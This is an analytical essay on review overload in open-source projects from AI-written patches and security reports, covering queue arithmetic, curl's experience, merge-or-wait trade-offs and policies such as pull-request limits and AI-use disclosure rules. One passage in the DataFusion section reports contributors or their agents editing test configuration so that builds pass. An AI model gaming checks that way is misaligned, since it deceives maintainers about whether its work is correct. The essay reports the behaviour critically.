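Suppose an average of L patches are already in the queue when a new one arrives. The new patch must wait for their reviews and then its own, and each review takes 1/c weeks, so it stays in the queue for W = (L + 1)/c weeks. If a patches arrive each week and each stays for W weeks, the average number present is L = aW. Substituting aW for L in the first equation gives the formula W = 1/(c − a).

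The table shows a project that can finish six items a week.

| Arrivals per week | Capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2.3 days | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 week | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 weeks | 11 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 weeks | 59 |
| 8 | 133% | No stable average | Grows by 2 a week |

Raising arrivals from 3 to 5 a week adds less than five days to the average wait, while raising them from 5 to 5.9 adds nine weeks. These are long-run averages, and at 5.9 a week it would take years of steady arrivals to reach them. Once a is larger than c, the backlog grows by a − c each week as long as the rates stay the same.

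The last row comes from a worked example. Eight reports arrive each week, each takes five hours, and the maintainers have 30 hours a week for them. They can finish only six, so two are left over every week and 104 are waiting after a year.

Only the eight is measured. It is the number curl received in the week before Stenberg's letter of 21 November, a fairly quiet week. Five hours is an assumption, near the middle of the one to eight hours that Aniszczyk and colleagues allow for triage. It also fits curl's 2025 figures, since three or four people spending half an hour to three hours each adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours. The 30 available hours are purely an assumption.

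The result is sensitive to how long each report takes. At 3 hours and 45 minutes per report, the project just about keeps up. At eight hours, it finishes fewer than four a week, and about 220 reports are waiting after a year.

Long before then, the wait for review grows longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline. After 39 weeks at the original rates, 78 reports are waiting, which is 13 weeks of work. From then on, if the maintainers review reports in order, a finder with that deadline will publish each new flaw before anyone has looked at the report.

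curl has more time available than this invented project. Stenberg's 50 hours and three hours from each of six colleagues would make 68, enough for 13 reports a week at five hours each. But five days with ten reports a day would bring 250 hours of work, nearly four weeks for the whole team even if nothing else arrived. Anthropic's 45 findings would have taken more than three weeks on the same assumptions. The letter of 14 November shows that the team had a provisional verdict on almost all of them after nine days. The findings must have taken less than five hours each, or the maintainers put in a lot of extra time, or both.

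Maintainers don't work strictly in the order reports arrive. On 15 September, Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours, although many other reports were open. Handling the most serious flaws first keeps their wait short even when the average wait is very long. But this works only if maintainers can quickly tell which reports are serious, and AI tools make that harder because they tend to overrate severity. It also makes low-severity reports wait even longer.

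### How much of the load is junk?

If most incoming patches were worthless, a project could get *a* back below *c* by rejecting those quickly. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, looked at how often maintainers call pull requests worthless. They searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label, and removed 173 false matches by hand. The remaining 1,786 pull requests were of every kind, not just security fixes.

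The monthly number of pull requests labelled "slop" rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed almost level until the data ended in July. Only 76 of the projects had any, and two of them, the AI library Transformers and the Python tool Click, accounted for 42 percent of these pull requests. Both counts are lower bounds, because many maintainers reject bad patches without labelling them. Some of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop".

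Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 labeled patches. This isn't an acceptance rate for machine-generated patches, because maintainers usually apply such a label after deciding to reject the change. Even a correct patch could get the label under Click's policy, which rules out generative AI altogether.

The reasons maintainers gave included duplication (76 pull requests), incorrect fixes (64) and failed builds (42). For 117, the only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues' table shows that 439 of the flagged pull requests, about a quarter, received no explanation, although they write that most received none.

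Most of these pull requests probably took little time to review. Half of the rejected ones closed within about six and a half hours, and a typical one had 37 changed lines and one comment. At ten minutes each, the 335 from July would have taken 56 hours in total, or about 45 minutes for each of the 76 projects. That is annoying, but it would not overwhelm many teams.

Submissions take the most review time when a maintainer can't reject them at a glance. Stenberg made this point when curl still paid rewards, writing that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets". A plausible patch with a subtle fault takes at least as long to review as a correct one. Getting rid of obvious junk would therefore help less than one might expect from the complaints about it, though saying no many times a day is also tiring, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

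### How a backlog makes itself worse

In practice, a long backlog tends to make patches arrive faster and reviews finish more slowly, although the queue model treats both rates as fixed.

Duplicate reports add to the backlog because many people run similar tools on the same code, and someone else may find and report a flaw while it waits for a fix. If each waiting report had a 2 percent chance per week of attracting a duplicate, and a duplicate took as long to check as the original, the project in the worked example would have about 180 reports waiting after a year instead of 104. Both the 2 percent chance and the equal checking time are assumptions, and a maintainer who remembers the original can close a duplicate quickly. But AI-written duplicates are long and detailed, and two reports may describe the same mistake through different symptoms, so recognising a duplicate takes some reading.

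Patches also go out of date while they wait for review. curl's developers make about 11 changes to the code per day, so a patch that waits 17 weeks is about 1,300 changes behind. Most of those changes won't touch the same lines, but if any do, the author has to rework the patch and a maintainer has to read it again. Even a patch that still applies needs fresh tests because the code around it has changed. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, maintainers gave an unresponsive author as a reason for flagging or closing 20 pull requests. In another 30 cases, somebody had already fixed the problem or a different pull request had replaced the patch.

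A maintainer under pressure can also review faster, but some of the faults they miss will come back as new reports. Suppose all eight weekly reports include a patch and, as in the earlier calculations, one patch in five is wrong and a careful maintainer misses 40 percent of the wrong ones. At five hours per patch, the project finishes six a week and merges 0.48 wrong ones. If the maintainer spends 3 hours and 45 minutes on each and misses 70 percent of the wrong ones, the project finishes all eight and merges 1.12 wrong ones. Even if every wrong patch merged eventually leads to a new report, hurrying adds only about 0.64 reports a week and lets the project finish two more.

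On these assumptions, hurrying reviews keeps the queue shorter but more than doubles the number of wrong fixes. The project's statistics would look better, but the additional wrong fixes would harm its users. A maintainer who judges by the length of the queue could easily conclude that careful review was a waste of time.

The most damaging response to overload is for reviewers to leave. In November 2026, a reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code stepped down. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* attributes the decision to the volume of AI-written patches and a shortage of reviewers. The article quotes the complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much".

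A new reviewer can't immediately take over in the kernel's memory management subsystem. Zhou and colleagues found that most review discussions there involve choosing between workable designs, which requires years of experience with the code. The departure also leaves more work for everyone who stays. Suppose the 30 hours in the worked example came from five people giving six hours each. If one of them leaves, the project finishes 4.8 reports a week instead of 6, the backlog grows by 3.2 a week instead of 2, and 166 reports are waiting after a year. The four who remain would need to give ten hours each to keep up.

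Some departures may not be due to AI. Daniel Gustafsson left curl's security team in October, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts network connections, plan to stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg gives no reason for either in his letter. A loss in one project can also affect others. curl can use Mbed TLS for its encrypted connections, and it may drop support for the library by the summer of 2027 if no new team takes it over.

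Extra submissions can also bring in people who help. In 2026, curl merged code from more than 200 people, a record, and Stenberg thinks AI tools gave many of the newcomers the confidence to take part. Five newcomers are among the 14 people with at least ten merged changes that year. Some volunteers now pick up bug reports and propose fixes.

At curl, Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's pull requests, and he suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents wrote. The project now limits each person to two open pull requests at once. Newcomers add to the number of patches straight away, but they add to review capacity only after learning enough to review other people's work, which most contributors never do.

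### What waiting costs

While a flaw waits for a fix, other people can find it. Stenberg believes somebody else would have found and reported the same 45 problems if curl hadn't asked Anthropic to scan its code. Projects had patched Garrity's 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that independent discovery happens, though not how often. At the 2 percent a week assumed above, a flaw that waits 17 weeks has a 29 percent chance of being found again.

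A duplicate report shows that a flaw is easy enough to find that two people have found it with common tools. Some of those who find it will be attackers, who won't report it. A project with a long queue therefore has good reason to review such a flaw sooner, even if its severity rating is unremarkable.

Merging a fix creates a new risk because attackers can then study it. curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks. For years, the project merged fixes for low and medium flaws as soon as they were ready, without mentioning security, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). If such fixes are spread evenly over the cycle, each is public for an average of 28 days before a release includes it. Few attackers would have read every change to curl to find an unlabelled security fix, but running an AI agent to do so is cheap.

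Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled these less serious flaws in public from the start. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, and hopes that more people will help check the fixes. According to Stenberg, as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes.

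Attackers can do the same, and there are often gaps to find. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' experiment, the attacking agent got past the first patch in 41 percent of runs. That figure doesn't measure how quickly the agent succeeded, and Stenberg doesn't say how long the researchers' searches take.

For curl's low- and medium-severity flaws, it matters little whether an attacker needs an hour or a week to turn a fix into an attack, because both attackers will usually finish well within the 28 days. A faster release would help only against the slower attacker.

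An attacker's speed matters much more for serious flaws, whose fixes curl merges about 48 hours before a release. An attacker who needs three hours to exploit the flaw, rather than three days, has nearly two days to attack before users can install a fixed version. curl can't avoid this by keeping the fix secret until just before the release, because its whole test system runs on public code. The fix for September's serious flaw was public for only about the last 48 hours, but users waited 29 days from the report to the release, even though the team had shortened the release cycle by two weeks.

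## Which patches could be merged with less human review?

Users stay exposed while a good patch waits for review, but a patch merged without review may be wrong. Maintainers with more patches than they can review have to weigh these two risks, usually for a whole category of patches at once.

### Merge now or wait for a reviewer?

For a patch that has passed its automatic checks, let p be the chance that it is still faulty, q the chance that a reviewer would catch the fault, and F the harm of merging a faulty patch. Let r be the daily chance of an attack through the unfixed flaw, D the number of days the patch would wait for review, and E the harm of an attack.

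Merging now does extra harm only if the patch is faulty and the reviewer would have caught it, so the expected harm is p × q × F. Waiting does extra harm only if the patch is good, on the simplifying assumption that a faulty one would have protected nobody. The chance of an attack during the wait is about r × D. Merging now is therefore better when

p × q × F < (1 − p) × r × D × E.

Suppose F is 1, an attack is ten times as bad (E = 10), a reviewer catches 60 percent of faults (q = 0.6), the daily chance of an attack is one in a thousand (r = 0.001), and the wait is 30 days (D = 30).

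| Chance that the patch is faulty (p) | Expected harm of merging now | Expected harm of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 | Merge |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.285 | Merge |

The two sides are equal when p is one in three. A typical patch from a good agent has a one-in-five chance of a fault, so on these figures a maintainer should merge it without waiting for a reviewer.

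But all the inputs are illustrative, and F = 1 is probably too low for a patch that leaves the flaw open. Suppose nobody notices the failed fix for a year, whereas a reviewer would have caught it after 30 days. At the same daily risk, the 335 extra days of exposure give F = 0.001 × 335 × 10 = 3.35. The break-even point then drops to 13 percent, and the one-in-five patch should wait.

A project can estimate D from its own queue and p by carefully reading a sample of past patches. The hardest inputs to estimate are r, F and E, because nobody has a full count of attacks on flaws that aren't yet public, and the harm depends on how each user runs the software. Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that no third party can judge an organisation's risk, because outsiders don't know its configuration, its other protections or the data nearby. The maintainer of a widely used library is an outsider to nearly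 all of its users. Yet the break-even point depends heavily on these inputs, falling from 33 to about 5 percent if F is ten times larger or r ten times smaller.

D should include only the days that review delays the fix for users. curl has an eight-week release cycle, so users get a patch reviewed in the third week on the same day as one merged unread in the first. Merging the patch early would protect nobody and would show attackers where the hole is. Merging it unread starts to make sense only when the review wouldn't finish in time for the release.

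Maintainers can also shorten D for an urgent patch by reviewing it before others. If attackers are already using the flaw and r is 0.05 a day, a three-day wait is worse than merging unless p is above about 70 percent. But a quick review by the right person is still better than none, because an hour's wait adds only about 0.02 in expected harm, far less than the 0.12 that reviewing a one-in-five patch would prevent.

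### What lowers the chance or the harm of a fault?

Small changes to well-tested code are less likely to be faulty than large ones, and a repeatable crash gives automatic checks something to test. A crash helps less when the faulty code is far from where the crash occurs, or when the program fails only occasionally. *From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,946 fixed bugs that syzbot, Google's automatic fuzzing service, found in the Linux kernel. About one fix in ten was outside the directory where the crash occurred. Among concurrency bugs, 44.7 percent had no input that would reproduce the crash, compared with 22.4 percent of other bugs.

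At least 4.1 percent of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection, even though all these patches had gone through the kernel's normal review. On 80 especially hard crashes from the collection, the best of 13 AI agent set-ups fixed only five. This result doesn't apply to ordinary bugs, because the developers' own first fix had needed revision in all 80 cases and the agents worked without the usual feedback from compiling and running their patches. But it does show that a crash report alone doesn't make a patch safe to merge unread.

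A faulty patch does less harm when a project can release it gradually and undo it quickly. At Meta, engineers send a change to a small part of the system first, watch the logs and roll it back if something goes wrong. But a library maintainer can't recall a release that thousands of products have already copied. Bai and colleagues point out that a bad kernel patch can stop a machine from starting.

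According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, developers should aim to fix a severe regression within two or three days of finding the change that caused it. But this helps only with faults that people notice. Undoing a security patch also reopens the flaw, after the patch has made its location public. Being able to undo a patch easily is therefore less useful for a security fix than for a new feature.

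Faulty patches can also make users slower to install later ones. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security. The most common reason they gave for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28 percent), ahead of lack of time (22 percent). Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, runs a company that co-sponsored the survey and wants to sell easier updates. Still, the answers suggest that if a project merges bad patches to save a month, its users could delay later updates by as long.

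### Approving a whole class of changes

Some large projects already merge thousands of changes that nobody reads one by one. Google's engineers sometimes make the same edit throughout the company's code, such as replacing an old function with a new one. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes* that the engineer proposing the edit first sends a short proposal to a group of about a dozen experienced engineers. If they agree, a tool splits the edit into small pieces and runs every test that depends on the changed files.

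A single "global approver" can then take responsibility for all the pieces. The approver knows what the edits should look like and uses software to approve those that match, so they only have to read the rest. Google merges thousands of changes a day this way. The group has rejected few proposals outright, and those were either of little value or too dangerous, such as replacing every `NULL` in the company's C++ code with the newer `nullptr`.

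Google adopted global approvers partly because the teams that owned the code trusted the engineers behind these edits so much that they often only skimmed the edits. One expert who studies the pattern probably catches more mistakes than a hundred colleagues who each glance at one piece. However, most of these edits are supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, whereas a security fix has to change it.

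The Linux kernel has a closer precedent for bug fixes. The tool Coccinelle applies a semantic patch, a rule written like an ordinary patch but with placeholders, wherever the code matches. Lawall and Muller (*Coccinelle*, 2018) count more than 6,000 kernel changes made with it over ten years, including 900 by kernel maintainers. The kernel's source code includes 59 of these rules, some of which fix bugs such as memory leaks and missing unlocks.

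An early Coccinelle rule replaced separate calls to reserve memory and then clear it with one function that does both. The rule automatically changed 166 calls in 146 files. A developer replied "Cool!", but the kernel's rules required the author to split the patch and send each part to the maintainer responsible, so getting the edits approved still took human work.

Five hours spent reviewing a rule like this one comes to less than two minutes for each of the 166 edits. But a mistake in the rule can make all the edits wrong together. If each edit had an independent 1 percent chance of a fault, the project would expect one or two faults. With a single rule that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number is the same, but the project gets either no faults or 166. Lawall and Muller warn that an incorrect rule can spread bugs throughout the code, and Coccinelle doesn't check whether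 a rule makes sense.

This saving depends on the edits all following one rule. If a model writes 166 fixes separately, it may make a different mistake in any of them. The Scapy fixes in Patch the Planet look like a class, but a maintainer could approve them as a group only if a fixed rule generated them or a script could confirm that each had the approved form.

### Meta's automatic approvals

Meta makes the same distinction in RADAR, a system that approves and merges low-risk changes to the company's code. If a fixed program generates the edits, Meta can approve the program once, but each edit written by a language model must pass a set of rules, a statistical risk estimate and an AI review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720.

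Engineers give Meta's coding agent a standard set of instructions for each kind of task. A new change qualifies only if earlier changes made with the same instructions have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have rarely reversed or rejected them. Meta also sets daily limits on how many changes can go through, and an approved change waits for a set time in which a person can still stop it.

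Engineers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth that of other changes. Since RADAR picks changes that look safe, we would expect low rates even if human review were very valuable. A fair test would randomly send some equally safe-looking changes to human reviewers, which Meta didn't do. A brief note provides better evidence. It reports that experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, q would be close to zero for those changes.

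The results don't transfer easily to security patches. RADAR excludes open-source code and any code that needs additional reviews. Its AI reviewer also counts "defensive programming additions" as a sign of safety. The one-line limit in the image library and the misplaced checks in many other faulty patches look like such additions, so a reviewer like this could let through a common kind of fault.

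### Automatic merging of dependency updates

Many projects already accept outside security fixes with little reading when they update the libraries they use. GitHub's Dependabot opens a pull request when a new version of a library comes out, and the project's tests show whether anything breaks. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) surveyed Dependabot users, 19 of whom asked for a way to merge some of these updates automatically. One said that their manual merging basically worked this way already.

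Passing tests provide limited protection against faulty updates. Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, examined 521 Java projects with good test suites. The tests exercised only 58 percent of the projects' calls to direct dependencies, the libraries they use themselves, and 20 percent of calls to indirect dependencies, the libraries those depend on. They then planted simple faults in the libraries of 262 projects, creating more than a million artificial updates. On average, the tests caught 47 percent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 percent in indirect ones.

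If 5 percent of updates contained a fault that affected the project, and the tests caught 47 percent of those, 2.7 percent of the updates that passed would still be faulty. That may be low enough to merge a security update at once, but the low rate would be mostly due to the library's developers rather than the tests. The researchers' tool, which traces whether changed code in the library can affect the project, caught 74 percent of faults in direct dependencies, but it also flagged harmless changes.

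None of these figures covers deliberate attacks. A malicious maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript library, hid code in it that stole bitcoin, and developers whose projects depended on it didn't notice. One Dependabot user who merged perhaps 60 updates a day worried about versions published by hackers, and wanted some authority to have people check the changes and mark them as secure.

Most users of a library assume that its maintainers review patches before merging them. If the maintainers merge machine-generated patches unread, and downstream projects merge the new version automatically, a patch can reach millions of users without anyone having read it. A library that many projects update automatically therefore needs more careful review than its size suggests.

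### Choosing fixes for stable kernels

Automated selection of patches in the Linux kernel has a longer public record, including its failures. The kernel's stable team backports suitable fixes from mainline, the main version. Developers can tag a fix for backporting but often forget, so Sasha Levin, who works on the stable kernels, runs a tool called AUTOSEL to find untagged ones.

The fixes that AUTOSEL selects have already gone through mainline review. The tool replaces a person's judgement on whether a change fixes something and belongs in an older version. During a dispute in February 2023, Levin counted the changes in the 5.15 stable kernel that later caused a regression for users.

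| Changes copied into Linux 5.15 | Number | Caused a regression | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged for stable by a developer | 3,676 | 170 | 4.62% |
| Not tagged | 10,553 | 434 | 4.11% |

The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Levin offered the figures as evidence that automatic selection does no worse than the developers' own choices. Eric Biggers, another kernel developer, thought they showed the opposite. Many of the untagged changes don't fix anything, so the number of regressions per real fix must be higher. If only half were fixes, the rate per fix would be 8.2 percent.

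Biggers also objected that AUTOSEL sometimes picks the second patch of a series without the first one it needs, and that Levin's method misses many of the resulting faults. He added that the untagged group includes fixes that people had requested by hand, often after months of use in mainline. Those fixes should cause fewer regressions, which would hide a higher rate among AUTOSEL's own picks. Levin accepted that the numbers were skewed but asked for evidence that AUTOSEL did worse. Nobody in the exchange had a count for AUTOSEL alone, so its regression rate remains unknown.

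Biggers's point about changes that fix nothing also affects the merge-or-wait comparison, because waiting does harm only if the patch closes a flaw that somebody can attack. With p at 4 percent and the other inputs as before, copying changes at once is better than waiting if at least one in 12 closes such a flaw. If a kernel fault is five times as harmful as assumed, the share must be about five in 12. A tool that picks many pointless changes can therefore do net harm even if few of them break anything.

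The developers also argued about how long a change should be in use before the stable team copies it. Biggers complained that AUTOSEL had picked one change after four days in mainline and that it had reached every long-term kernel after 12 days. Matthew Wilcox suggested to Levin that the tool should ignore untagged changes until about the fourth test version of a new kernel. Levin replied to Biggers that few people run the test versions, so many regressions appear only once a change is in a stable release. If so, a waiting period would miss those regressions.

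Stable kernels still have regressions. In *LKFT Test Stats*, the engineering organisation Linaro lists 83 that its tests found in 2025, a year with 212 long-term releases. In January 2026, the stable team reversed a change that had caused problems on laptops already on sale and, according to *ChangeLog 6.18.4* (2026), "doesn't actually fix any current issues". The log doesn't record whether a tool or a person had chosen the change.

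AUTOSEL's proposals now include explanations written by a language model, under a heading that warns they "may be completely bogus", as in Levin's proposal of a graphics fix for version 6.19. The proposals still go out by email so that developers can object before a release. Full manual review may not last much longer. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reports that three or four developers review every stable change, calls this unsustainable in the long term, and expects more automation.

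### The case for reading every patch

Someone should be responsible for the code a project releases, and it is hard for people to be responsible for changes they have not read. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists ownership and accountability among the purposes of review, and asks what independent evidence remains when one model approves another model's work. It also argues that having a person read every line would limit the whole process to the speed of human review, and recommends matching the amount of review to the risk.

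Google's practice suggests that a person can be responsible for a rule instead of for each edit. The global approver knows what can go wrong and decides which edits to check. At Meta, an engineer whose changes qualify for automatic approval must belong to a team with someone on call to deal with problems. Few volunteer projects have anyone on call. A project shouldn't merge a class of patches automatically unless it can name a person who will watch that class and stop the merges when something goes wrong.

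Maintainers of the affected code also need a way to opt out. A kernel developer complained online that every change of theirs that AUTOSEL had picked was pointless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads the stable kernel work, answered that maintainers of any part of the kernel can ask for the tool to skip their files. This safeguard is useful, but the busiest maintainers are the least likely to notice that they need it.

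People also learn a system by reviewing changes to it. If nobody reads the patches, the project may later have no one who can judge a difficult one, which would lower q for the patches that most need review. Adams and colleagues examined this trade-off at Meta and found it favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They expect this could change as automation spreads.

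Reading a random sample would preserve some of this knowledge and measure p. Suppose a project merges 200 patches of one kind automatically and a maintainer reads 20 of them. If one in five patches is faulty and the maintainer catches 60 percent of the faulty ones they read, the chance of finding at least one is 92 percent. If one in 20 is faulty, the chance is 46 percent. A sample can therefore show that many patches of one kind are faulty, but it won't find most of the faulty ones.

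Rare disasters are harder to guard against. If one faulty patch in a thousand does 5,000 times the usual harm, the average F rises from 1 to 6, yet a project could merge hundreds of patches without seeing such a case. A clean record is weak evidence even about ordinary faults. By the 3/n rule used for fuzzing, a project that has merged 60 patches without a fault can conclude only that p is probably below 5 percent, and only if someone would have noticed a fault. So a project should exclude code from reduced review where a disaster is possible, such as login checks, encryption and the software update system, however good its record is elsewhere.

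Finally, the people harmed usually had no say in the decision. According to a comment on LWN, customers have noticed regressions in Google's Container-Optimized OS, which builds on stable kernels. The commenter had told the team to test more and not to assume that each new version has fewer bugs that matter to them. A large company can follow that advice, but someone whose photo viewer includes the image library probably doesn't know the library exists.

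Users don't choose the risk of patches merged unread, but they don't choose the risk of a long review queue either, so waiting isn't always preferable. Because users don't choose these risks, projects have reason to publish their rules for merging patches with less review and to mark the patches that nobody has read, so that distributors can decide whether to hold them back. A project with enough people can also offer an early release for users who want fixes at once and a later one for those who would rather wait.

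### How much review does each type of patch need?

The minimums below are a judgement based on this evidence, because no project has tested them as a set. They apply only to patches that build, pass the project's tests and, if someone can reproduce the original attack, stop it.

| Type of patch | Least human review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same edit in many places, made by a fixed rule | One full review of the rule, plus a sample of the results | Every edit shares the rule's mistakes, so reading them all adds little |
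| Similar fixes that a model wrote separately | Full review of the first few, then a random sample if those are good | Each fix can be wrong in its own way |
| Security update to a library the project uses | None if the project trusts the publisher, has tests for the functions it calls and can go back to the old version | The library's maintainers should have reviewed it, but the project's tests may miss half of the faults |
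| Reviewed fix copied unchanged into an older version | A short check that the older code has the same flaw and any earlier changes the fix needs | The fix is probably right for the main version but may not suit the old one |
| Small memory-safety fix in well-tested code, with a repeatable crash | A short review of the cause and the expected result, before the release | Even a good agent's patch is wrong about one time in five |
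| Fix that changes which inputs the program accepts | Full review by someone who knows what users rely on | Tests seldom cover the choice between rejecting and repairing an input |
| Concurrency fix, or any fix without a repeatable crash | Full review by an expert on that code | The automatic checks have little to test |
| Permissions, login, encryption or the update system | Full review by two people, one of them a security expert | A fault may cause no visible failure until an attack, and the harm can be extreme |
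| Urgent fix for a flaw that attackers are already using | Immediate review by one expert, and a second, fuller review after the release | Days of waiting are costly, but an hour is not |

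## What have projects, companies and governments changed, and has it helped?

Besides reviewing low-risk patches less closely, projects can try to receive fewer patches or better ones, get senders to do more of the checking, or find more reviewers. Most attempts date from 2026, and only a few have before-and-after figures.

### Limits on open pull requests

In the summer of 2026, Apache DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests, and the number then rose sharply. One account opened 12 in under three hours, so probably nobody had read them first. According to Lamb, the project responded by limiting anyone without write access (permission to change the project's code directly) to three open pull requests at once, not counting drafts. It also turns away agents that work without meaningful human oversight. A script identifies prolific authors, and the maintainers close their requests if they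 ignore review comments or paste in an agent's unedited replies. The automatic tests now run in each contributor's own copy of the project, called a fork, and use that contributor's computing allowance.

Moving the tests cut the wait for them to start from more than seven hours, on the worst days of the autumn, to minutes. But contributors control their own forks, and Raskin and colleagues found pull requests in which the author, or an agent, had edited the test configuration to make the build pass. Maintainers should therefore check that a change hasn't touched those files.

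The queue has not shrunk. It reached 500 by mid-October and was still growing on 1 December, at least six weeks after the limit came in. It might have grown faster without the limit, but one project's figures aren't enough to tell. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month also more than tripled between June and October. A limit of three per person doesn't restrict how many people contribute, so 167 people can still fill a queue of 500.

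GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, had made such limits a standard setting by July. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, and that maintainers can exempt people they trust. Projects have no agreed basis for choosing a limit. MapServer's *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* (2026) records that when a developer of the mapping program proposed three, a colleague replied "your guess is as good as mine".

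A limit restricts how many requests each person can have open at once, but not how many they send over time, so it works least well for the maintainers who reject bad patches fastest. By the queue formula L = aW, someone who always has three requests open can send 3/W per unit of time, where W is how long each one stays open. That is three a week if each stays open for a week, but 11 a day if maintainers close each one after six and a half hours, the typical time for rejected "slop".

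Limiting how many pull requests each person can have open also does little when most senders send only one patch. Raskin and colleagues found that 256 people opened the 291 flagged pull requests at Click. Even if 255 of them had opened one each and the last person had opened the other 36 at the same time, a limit of three would have blocked only 33.

GitHub has published maintainers' praise for the pull request limits but no measurements of their effect. An AutoGPT maintainer says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. Reviewers' motivation could matter as much as the length of the queue, since tired reviewers sometimes leave. A limit in one project barely affects people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once. GitHub is also considering controls for them.

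### Bans and disclosure rules

Outright bans on AI-written code are less common than one might expect from the public debate. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found rules on AI use in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3 percent allow or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 percent forbid it. Two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by testing and understanding the change.

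A ban doesn't stop people from sending AI-written patches. Click has a complete ban, yet it had the second-highest number of flagged pull requests in the study by Raskin and colleagues. Some of those requests probably arrived before the ban, and a ban gives maintainers more reason to flag a patch. A ban does save reading time, because a maintainer who recognises AI-written code can close the request without judging whether the code is right.

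A ban saves review time, but it also makes a project lose useful patches if the code is good. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that AI had some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests it receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that the fixes used to be plain wrong or superficial but have mostly become roughly right over the past year. Bans also work best on the senders who cause the least trouble. Google, for example, checks projects' rules and withholds its machine-generated patches from those that ban them, while a careless sender may never read the rules.

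Some projects have gone further and stopped accepting outside code. According to Latent Space, the drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every external pull request. The developers of Flue treat outside requests as suggestions and use their own agents to write whatever they decide to build. This removes the queue of outside patches, but the team still has to review what its own agents write, and it still receives vulnerability reports.

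Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require contributors to disclose AI use, but the form of disclosure varies. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks contributors to name the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line in the change's description. It forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default. The Linux kernel also asks for an "Assisted-by" line, and allows only people to add the sign-off that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. Other projects ask for a short note, and only if AI wrote a "significant" part of the contribution.

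If a contributor discloses which model wrote a patch, the maintainer can have a model from a different AI developer review it and can look for the faults that agents commonly make. But the people whose patches most need this warning seem to be the least likely to give it. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9 percent of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop, and in another 1.6 percent after a maintainer asked. Many of the projects may have had no disclosure rule at the time, so these figures don't show how often people break such rules.

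Of these policies, 98.2 percent cover code, but only 31.3 percent cover issues, bugs or security reports, the kind of work that has put curl under pressure.

### Fewer false alarms

A project can reduce unnecessary reports by writing a threat model, a document that explains what the software is and isn't meant to protect against. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other cloud projects, recommends listing the kinds of bug that people often report but aren't vulnerabilities. For instance, if a program can run only with full administrator rights, its ability to delete any file is not a vulnerability. The image library's threat model might classify a garbled picture as an ordinary bug and any write outside the colour table as a vulnerability.

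Senders can give this document to their scanning tools, and maintainers can give it to a model along with each new report and ask it which protection the flaw breaks. CNCF also wants every report to include a working attack on the real program. It has seen attacks that ran only against code a model had written to resemble the program.

CNCF has no figures on how many false alarms this prevents, but judging by curl's numbers, it could help a lot. About 43 percent of curl's reports in 2026 described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. At that rate, the project in the earlier example, which receives eight security reports a week and can finish six, would get between three and four such reports a week. If a threat model led senders to file three of those as ordinary public bugs, the project would no longer fall behind on security reports. Somebody would still have to fix the bugs, but without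 secrecy or a deadline, and more people could help. The benefit depends on senders reading the threat model, or on an AI model sorting the reports correctly.

Changing the rewards is another way to discourage weak reports. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub has split its bug bounty programme into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports. curl stopped paying for reports, and they later returned in greater numbers and with better quality.

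### What newcomers lose

Before AI tools, writing even a poor patch took some effort. Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you* that this effort suggested the author might be worth teaching. Maintainers can no longer tell from a long, polished pull request whether the person behind it spent a week on the problem or one minute.

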